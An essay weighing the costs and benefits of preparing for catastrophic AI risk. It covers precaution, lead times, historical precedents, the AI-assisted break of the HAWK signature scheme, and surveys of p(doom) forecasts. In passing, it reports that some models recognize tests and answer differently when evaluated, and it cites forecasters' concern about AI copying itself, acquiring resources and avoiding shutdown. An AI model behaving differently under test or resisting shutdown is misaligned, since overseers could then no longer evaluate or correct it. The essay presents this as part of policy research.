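Another mistake is to ignore *background risk*, the chance that something else will destroy humanity. Thorstad starts from an earlier estimate that a $250 billion programme against biological threats would, on one set of assumptions, save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. If humanity also faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. So the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less long-run benefit they should expect from removing any single danger.

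The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay at the level the planet can support, although standard models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion.

These are strong objections to claims that preventing extinction is worth trillions of lives, but they barely affect calculations about people now alive. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, a person with 40 years left to live would lose only about 4% of that time on average. Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion benefit would still be well above the cost after a 4% reduction.

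Thorstad has another criticism that does affect the case for preparing. In a December 2025 post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When a critic argues that a claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported, the other side offers no new evidence, but replies that the claim surely has at least a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high.

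Thorstad answers that people could make endless claims about the future, and that most of these must have a probability far below 1% because they contradict each other. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be dreadful, but its dreadfulness is no reason to give it a 1% chance. The probability also falls when an argument depends on several uncertain claims. If an argument needs three independent claims and each has a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

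Thorstad was mainly criticizing the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who replied in the comments that the 1% was only an illustration and that the carols are far less credible than the claims in dispute. Yetter-Chappell argued that showing a claim to be unproven, or even improbable, does not show that it is safe to ignore.

They are both right, and people make both errors in the dispute about AI. When Lambert says that extinction is too improbable to discuss, he needs to say roughly how improbable, because a probability of one in 1,000 would be well worth discussing. When someone who favours preparing says "but you can't rule it out", the same is true of the carols. The evidence about cyberattacks and biological weapons matters partly because it gives reasons for a probability, whereas people who use the gambit only assert one.

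### When caution is also dangerous

Bengio concludes that governments should follow the *precautionary principle*. In its mild form, this means that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against a serious danger. In its strong form, it means that nobody may do something that could be very harmful until they have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because refusing to act can be very harmful too. A regulator who delays a new medicine protects people from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. If the principle forbids approving the medicine without proof of safety, it should also forbid withholding the medicine.

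AI could raise the same problem on a huge scale. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would eventually lead to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, which is itself a catastrophe. Bengio accepts that delay has downsides, but thinks it may be worth finding a cure for cancer "a bit later" to avoid a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom.

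Economists who weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction reach very different answers. Jones (2024) found that a fairly large one-time risk could be worth taking for economic growth of 10% a year if AI also helped people live much longer. Otherwise, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the growth is worth the risk only if people still value extra income highly once they are rich. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner assumed even faster growth, of 30% a year, and still concluded that society should develop such AI only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28%. The answers differ mainly because economists disagree about how much wealth and longer lives are worth compared with the risk of losing everything, which no experiment with AI could settle.

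A fair calculation therefore has to include the harm that a precaution might cause. If *q* is the yearly probability that the measure itself leads to some large harm, and *M* is the size of that harm, the measure is worthwhile when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *M*

In the worked example, a measure that removed a tenth of a 0.1% risk was worth $10 billion a year. A one in 10,000 chance each year that the measure would itself cause an equally large catastrophe would cancel that benefit. It could cause one if, say, a government restricted AI that finds software flaws, and hospitals and power companies then failed to repair a flaw that a hostile state had found without such AI.

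Sunstein's objection applies much more to some precautions than to others. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so *q* is close to zero and the simpler formula is adequate. A ban on developing more capable models might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also delay medicines and defences for years, so its supporters need to estimate *q* × *M* as well as *p*.

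## The reply that preparation must come before more capable systems

A measure can be worth its cost, by the break-even test, whether a government starts it today or in five years. People who want to prepare before more capable systems arrive think governments will rarely be able to wait safely for proof of a danger, because most defences take years to build and the first conclusive proof may be damage that nobody can undo. If governments could buy a working defence overnight, they could wait for proof and avoid paying for protection against dangers that never appeared.

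*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and compares regulating it to the climate negotiations of the 1990s. Small island states wanted action then, although the scientific consensus that people were warming the planet was weaker than it is now. By the time the proof was conclusive, it might have been too late to save the islands.

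### Lead time

The *lead time* of a defence is the time from the start of work on it until it takes effect. This includes research, trials and manufacturing for a vaccine, and drafting, passage and enforcement for a law.

Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in year 3 and the defence against it takes five years to build. If work starts now, the defence will be ready in year 5, and people will be exposed for two years. If everyone waits for proof, and the proof comes only with the capability, the defence will be ready in year 8, and people will be exposed for five years. With a 1% chance of the harm in each exposed year, the total chance is about 2% if work starts now and 4.9% if it starts in year 3.

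The benefit of starting now depends on the lead time:

| Lead time of the defence | Chance of harm if work starts now | Chance of harm if work starts in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 years | 6.8% | 9.6% |

Work on a defence that takes one year doesn't have to start now, because it could begin in year 2 and still finish in time. So the argument for starting now applies only to defences that take a long time, and anyone who makes that argument should say which defence they mean and how long it would take.

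Waiting is also less risky if a convincing warning comes before the capability does. A warning in year 1 would leave three exposed years instead of five. Some sceptics expect such warnings because they think AI will improve gradually. Yampolskiy replies in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier survey written without Ambartsoumean, that nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so it is prudent to be ready for the worst case. That is reasonable when preparation takes few resources, but less so when it takes many.

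The capability may also never arrive, in which case the money is wasted. Suppose the defence costs $10 billion, removes the danger completely once it works, and has a 50% chance of being needed. Starting now costs $10 billion either way, while waiting costs $10 billion only if the capability arrives, or $5 billion on average. Starting early costs an extra $5 billion on average and lowers the chance of the harm by about 1.5 percentage points, so it is worth it if the harm would cost more than about $340 billion. If the capability had only a 10% chance of arriving, the harm would have to cost more than about $3 trillion, which is still only about a fifth of what Covid-19 is thought to have cost the United States.

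Delaying the capability helps much as starting the defence earlier does. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by about six weeks in late 2026. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. In the example, a 90-day delay would lower the chance of harm by about a quarter of a percentage point if people kept working on the defence in the meantime. Defences that take five years would need a much longer delay or a much earlier start.

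### Keeping options open

Economists have a more general version of this argument. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. They found that waiting can be worthwhile even when building looks better on average.

Suppose a dam would be worth $20 million. The valley it would flood is worth either nothing or $36 million, with equal probability, and a survey next year will show which. The valley is worth $18 million on average, so building the dam now looks better than keeping the valley. But waiting for the survey is worth $27 million on average, because people can keep the valley if it is worth $36 million and otherwise build the dam a year late, for a benefit of $18 million.

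Waiting is better because it lets people act on what they learn, which they could not do after flooding the valley. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that ability *quasi-option value*. *Metis AI* (2026) points out that an ordinary expected-value calculation tends to understate it by treating the decision as a one-time choice. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea might apply outside environmental economics.

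Releasing an open-weight model, like building the dam, can't be undone, whereas a company that holds the model back for six months can still release it later. If six months of testing might reveal something important, the company has a reason to wait even if it expects the release to do more good than harm.

But money spent on a defence also cannot be recovered, so the same theory can favour delay. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the two effects in climate policy. A government that waits will know more before it spends, but meanwhile the damage from emissions becomes harder to reverse. Studies with realistic assumptions typically find that the irreversible damage matters more, which favours acting early. Nobody can measure the two effects nearly as well for AI.

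The theory doesn't always favour caution, either. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) examines when the prospect of learning more should make people more careful today, and finds that it does so for every kind of new information only if their preferences belong to what appears to be a "restricted class". Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine.

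Decision-makers can often take a small step instead of either committing or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm can adopt it at once, do nothing, or pay for a small pilot to learn more while leaving the main decision open. Early research on defences is similar to a pilot. In the model, a pilot has value only if it improves what the firm can do later. Similarly, pausing AI development gives governments time to learn, but that time is of little use if they would do the same thing whatever they learned.

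### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atom and releases more neutrons, which hit other atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a warning against relying on experts who say that a breakthrough in AI is impossible or very far away.

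The story is a good reason to doubt such confident dismissals, but a weaker reason to think that danger can arrive overnight, because Szilard had only an idea. He didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin obtained the results that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

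The example is also selective. People retell Rutherford's remark because he was wrong, and they have mostly forgotten the experts who rightly dismissed an idea.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb also set a precedent for checking a danger in advance. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report in 1946, a year after the first test. They also concluded that such a reaction was unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable".

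The check is a good model for preparation in that it took little effort and dealt with a harm that nobody could have reversed. But the physicists had equations for how fast hot air gains and loses energy. AI researchers have nothing comparable, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Good equations are not always enough either. In 1954 American physicists misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted.

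### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that some of the altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year, then relaxed them as researchers gained experience and the work proved safer than many had feared.

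Asilomar shows that scientists can pause their research before an accident forces them to, and that early rules need not be permanent. It is unclear whether the pause prevented a disaster, because the research might not have caused one anyway.

It would also be much harder to repeat with AI. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, so the agencies that funded them could enforce the rules. Few of them had anything to sell, and a few months' delay did them little harm. Leading AI companies rely on private money and compete with one another to sell their models.

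### HAWK

A more recent case comes from cryptography. A *digital signature* lets a computer check that a message or software update really comes from its supposed sender. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could forge most signatures in use today. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore announced a call for additional signature schemes that would withstand such computers. It received 50 submissions, accepted 40 into the first round and had narrowed them to 14 by October 2024 (NIST 2025). *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (NIST 2026) announced on 14 May that one of the 14, HAWK, was among the nine still in contention.

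Eleven weeks later HAWK was out of the competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a researcher with no expertise in this branch of cryptography had the company's Mythos Preview model look for a way to break HAWK. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to require about 2<sup>64</sup> steps, but the new attack needs about 2<sup>38</sup>, or 67 million times fewer. It takes less than four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

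The larger versions remained impractical to attack. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would have cancelled much of its advantage over its rivals. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

No one had to replace anything, because no one was using HAWK yet. If the weakness had been discovered after ten years of use, engineers might have had to update millions of devices while attackers were already forging signatures.

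The case is weaker evidence of abilities unique to AI than it might seem. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Saarinen adds that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack.

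HAWK was also unusually easy to give up because it was in a competition meant to expose weak designs, other candidates could replace it, and the people who found the flaw reported it. By contrast, an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its own new model risks losing a product it has spent a great deal of money on.

Early warnings can also be false. In June 2026 four other researchers published a suspected attack on HAWK that would have been far more damaging. Saarinen tested it with the help of AI models and found after about two days that one of its assumptions appeared to be wrong. Withdrawing HAWK at the first alarm would have turned out to be the right decision, but the designers would have made it for a bad reason.

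### Encryption already in use

Dealing with a weakness takes much longer when people already depend on the system. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. A later upgrade cannot protect messages that have already been copied, and the agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can.

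The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for such cases. If the time that information must stay secret plus the time an upgrade will take is longer than the time until attackers can break the old encryption, some information will be exposed too early. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the upgrade takes five years, and attackers will be able to read the old encryption in eight. The last records sent before the upgrade is complete must stay secret until year 15, but attackers will be able to read them in year 8. To avoid this, the hospital should have started the upgrade seven years ago.

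British and American officials say there is no immediate threat, but they have not published the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how serious they are. Organizations can already start moving to post-quantum standards, though, because NIST published its first ones in August 2024, after about eight years of work. NIST developed them in response to quantum computers, and they now offer a defence against weaknesses that AI has helped to find. If NIST had waited for a working quantum computer, there might be no standards to move to.

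### The case for waiting

The best-known objection to early preparation comes from Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, who in 2015 compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the danger is distant and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. People who have never set foot on Mars don't know what an overcrowded Mars would need, so anything they did about it now would probably be wasted effort.

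This objection is serious because early work often aims at the wrong problem, as Szilard's did when he tested the wrong elements. In the example with a five-year defence, starting now lowered the chance of harm by 2.9 percentage points, assuming the defence fitted the danger. If the chance of that were only one in four, the average benefit would fall to about 0.7 points.

Russell answers that humanity is more like people who are planning to move to Mars without having considered what they will breathe there. That comparison better fits companies that are openly trying to build superintelligence. Yampolskiy replies to those who think the danger is far off that safety may take longer to develop than the dangerous capability, so having plenty of time is "a feature, not a bug". This is true, but it doesn't help anyone who can't tell what to work on.

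Ng's objection was also stronger in 2015 than it is now. Researchers can now study the systems that worry them, and some of the dangers are quite specific, as recent tests of AI hacking show. His objection is still a good one against detailed plans for controlling a superintelligence that nobody knows how to build.

Some preparations are useful against many dangers, so predicting the right one matters less. In cryptography, an organization can design its systems so that it can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. That ability would have been just as useful if a promising post-quantum scheme like HAWK had failed after people started using it.

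Another objection is that people learn to make technology safe by using it. Engineers made flying much safer by investigating crashes, and they could not have foreseen every fault before the planes flew. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that supports this view. Language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but they still did about as well on standard tests, so someone relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

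Learning from use works well when the first failures are small enough to survive and clear enough to understand. Developers can reasonably improve a chatbot's medical advice this way, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic.

Early rules can also make mistakes hard to correct. Some governments require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers, which this threshold does not count. If the threshold is in a law, legislators may need years to change it. Bengio suggests laws that set out general principles and let a regulator adapt the details, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would give the regulator a lot of power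 and leave companies less certain about what the law requires.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio's main answer to those who would rather wait is that nobody knows when AI will match human experts, while laws and treaties can take years or decades. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought such abilities were decades away. Bengio concludes that we should have "very strong evidence" before deciding there is nothing to worry about.

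The point about slow institutions is convincing. But the demand for very strong evidence needs a limit, because few people could meet it for every disaster somebody might imagine. A cheap precaution needs less evidence of danger than an expensive one.

Bengio and colleagues describe the problem more neutrally, without recommending particular policies, and call it the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes from month to month, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear. Governments that act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The evidence is slow to appear partly because researchers still can't reliably explain why models do what they do, and partly because companies don't share everything they know about their models.

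One way to reduce the dilemma is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to what action. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks. Some of these include *if-then commitments*, which might require the company to restrict access to a model if it shows a certain dangerous ability. Governments could similarly pass laws that take effect only when a specified danger appears.

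Suppose that, of the five years in the earlier example, two are spent debating what to do and passing a law, and three are spent building the defence. If a government debated and passed the law now, but waited for proof in year 3 before building, the defence would be ready in year 6. People would be exposed for three years, with about a 3% chance of harm, compared with 4.9% if the government did nothing until year 3. If the capability never arrived, the government would have wasted only the cost of planning.

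This works only if someone notices the dangerous ability in time, which is harder now that some models recognize tests.

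## How far the probabilities can be trusted

Both sides rely on probabilities. Lambert calls extinction too improbable to discuss, while the case for preparing depends on a probability above the break-even point. But nobody has a tested way to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *The problem with P(doom)* ("P(doom)" is short for "probability of doom"), the economist Tim Harford (2026) mocks the figures people quote, including Hubinger's. He asks "why not just make up a number" if keeping track of all the considerations is too hard.

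### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences in late 2023. Some were asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second possibility is included in the first and can't be more likely, so the wording probably influenced the answers a good deal. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to reply, and only 17% of the people invited to the previous round, in 2022, did so.

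The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and experts on various dangers could earn money by persuading one another. They estimated the chances of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the medians for AI, and the experts' were about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction.

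Both exercises predate the current systems. In May and June 2026 the institute put similar questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The institute then asked four leading AI models much the same thing and published the results in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

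The highest recent figure comes from a study reported in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). Its respondents saw a 20% chance that within five years AI would do something "catastrophic" that harmed humanity or caused a million deaths. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, which appears to describe the same study, says the researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts did this over three rounds in late 2025. Many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

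| Who answered | When | Event caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 12% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction, by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% |
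| Delphi panel | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm or a million deaths, within five years | 20% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | Death of over a tenth of humanity, by 2030 | 0.3% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | The same, by 2050 | 2% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | The same, by 2100 | 5% |
| AI models | September 2026 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity, by 2030 | 0.47% |
| AI models | September 2026 | The same, by 2050 | 6% |
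| AI models | September 2026 | The same, by 2100 | 12.3% |

Someone could believe both the 20% and the 0.3%, because the first is for a million deaths and the second is for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many. The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5%, while AI became far more capable. But the institute asked different people each time, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried. In 2022, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and includes many people who worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

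Small changes in wording can matter even more. When researchers asked the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and one in 15 million with another. Few people have stable opinions about such small chances.

The AI models' forecasts deserve little weight for now, though that may change soon. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, about a year earlier than the trend cited in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* had implied. But the four models disagree too, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and skill at predicting near-term events may not carry over to events in 2050.

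Some surveys avoid the problem of estimating tiny probabilities by asking what should be done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That counts against the idea that only a fringe is worried, but it doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, because a researcher could favour slowing down over a 1% risk, a 50% risk or lost jobs.

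### Why debate changes few minds

If forecasters disagreed only because some knew more than others, their estimates should move closer together after they share information. In the 2022 tournament, few participants' estimates did, even among the most active.

To find out why, the institute then ran a smaller study, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds and would be known by 2030.

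Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found for resolving their disagreement was whether outside evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected the answer to a question like this to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They agreed much more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years.

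So most of the sceptics thought that AI could do harm, but they expected the world to change more slowly. They also had general views about how often things go wrong, which nothing they learned about AI by 2030 was likely to change, so a few more years of evidence will probably not settle the matter. It also means that an outsider can't safely assume that either group has overlooked something obvious.

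Individual experts are also unsure, and a median of 5% shows neither their uncertainty nor the disagreement between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) examined forecasts on many questions about AI and traced roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### The case against using the numbers

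Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. They think people forget this when the subject is AI, because a number looks like the result of a calculation. Lina Khan said that her P(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, of 15% made her a techno-optimist. This bewildered experts, because a 15% chance would be an emergency.

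They also object on political grounds, arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not one. They don't object to companies or scholars making forecasts for their own use.

Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a *reference class*. Car insurers do this with accidents. An insurer's estimate may vary by perhaps 20% depending on which past drivers it picks, which is accurate enough to set a price. Human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several substitutes, including other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The estimates for these ran from zero to 0.056%. Their ordinary weighted average was about one in 19,000, but another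 standard average, the geometric mean, was about one in 270,000. Freitas-Groff notes that AI may be more dangerous than these other causes because it could act on purpose.

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents. No one has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the outcome depends on inventions and political decisions instead of orbits. The forecasters' written reasons in the 2022 tournament support their view. Participants speculated, as any layperson could, about whether AI might persuade its operators to give it control, or might leave Earth alone and look for resources in space.

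Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record can't make up for the lack of precedents or theory, because no record could reveal whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. If they answer separate sets of questions, with probabilities spread evenly from zero to one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

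Those numbers are so large mainly because very few of the questions concern rare events. If both forecasters answered the same thousand questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, the accurate one would expect about five of the events to happen and the other would expect ten. That difference is usually enough to tell them apart. So people can test forecasts of rare events if they have enough events of the same kind. The main obstacle to testing forecasts of extinction is, again, that there is no reference class. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a scholarly review of how people estimate existential risks, quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions are not open to experimental verification "at least not more than once".

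Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to forecast it. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is also unlimited, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about reasons to guess low, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people. That rule is defensible for a court or a legislature, but it does not help anyone estimate the risk.

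The objection is strongest against estimates of extinction and much weaker against estimates of misuse, because governments have records of many past pandemics, wars, terrorist attacks and computer crimes. Shulman and Thornley, for example, could start from how often severe pandemics have occurred. How much AI adds to past rates is uncertain, but laboratory trials and counts of attacks can narrow it down. The institute's dashboard of AI forecasts also covers smaller events, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If enough of these occur, people will be able to check the forecasters' record.

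### Asteroid YR4 and speculative risk

In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course was already set, but measurements of it were imprecise, and further observations soon all but ruled out a collision. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this estimate with an analyst's 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade. More observation would not help that analyst much, because the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

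They call a risk *speculative* if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. By this definition, the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative too, because the argument for it depends on assumptions about how AI systems work and how people use them that research can test. They therefore think governments should fund that research, and studies of how attackers actually use AI, before considering drastic measures.

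The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that anyone can set such risks apart and give them lower priority. The asteroid example partly supports this reply. While the chance of YR4 hitting stood at 2%, it was sensible to spend time tracking it, and if an impact had been due the next week, it would have been sensible to evacuate people too. Similarly, a coin that has already landed unseen under a cup is worth the same bet as one that hasn't been tossed.

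The distinction does affect how much further research can help. Telescopes could settle the question about YR4 years before 2032, so waiting for better measurements did little harm. Research on AI may not give such a clear answer, partly because some models answer differently when they detect that they are being tested. The danger from future AI systems also depends on how developers build them, whereas an asteroid's orbit is already set. Because human decisions affect the risk, misalignment resembles nuclear war as much as it resembles YR4.

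### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. In the previous worked example, a measure costing $1 billion a year was worth buying if the chance of a catastrophe was more than one in 10,000 each year. Officials who understand those terms and turn the measure down are acting as if the chance were lower, even if they give no estimate.

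Probabilities expressed in words are no safer to rely on than numbers. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that an assessment in *The Lancet* lists the malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century and describes the likelihood of both as "low". A reader could take "low" to mean 5% or one in a million, and those call for very different policies.

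Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the risk is zero. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader also asked why policies should not have to make sense if the risk turns out to be high.

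A rough calculation suggests that the disagreement matters mainly for very expensive measures. The sceptical group's 0.12% by 2100 comes to about one in 64,000 a year. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a measure that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth about $125 billion a year to the world. The concerned group's 20% would make the same measure worth about $20 trillion a year, a sizeable share of world output. Both groups should therefore support a programme costing a few billion dollars if they believe it would work that well. They should disagree about a measure as expensive as halting AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about unreliable numbers matters most for decisions of that size.

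Another comment on the essay argues that estimates of AI risk have no baseline in which nobody tries to prevent a catastrophe, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. Forecasters seldom mention this difficulty. An estimate of the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth usually does assume that nobody tries to deflect it, so it can help people decide whether to try. But someone who gives a 2% chance of AI catastrophe may be assuming that governments will take strong precautions, and in that case the 2% is not a reason to skip them.

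### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sceptics sometimes offer an argument that makes the risk look tiny, but such an argument may contain a mistake, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about fears that a new particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would destroy the Earth. Physicists had dismissed those fears with calculations.

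Suppose an argument shows that the chance of a disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument has a flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1%. The total is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the argument's own answer, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. By the earlier example, a measure worth $10 million a year at one in a million would now be worth about $1 billion.

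Putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million is a very strong claim, and few arguments about people and technology are reliable enough to support it. Even calculations based on well-tested physics can be wrong, as they were for a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Allowing for the chance of flawed reasoning makes little difference to moderate estimates. If a forecaster says 1%, and there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed and the true figure is 5%, the estimate rises only to 1.04%.

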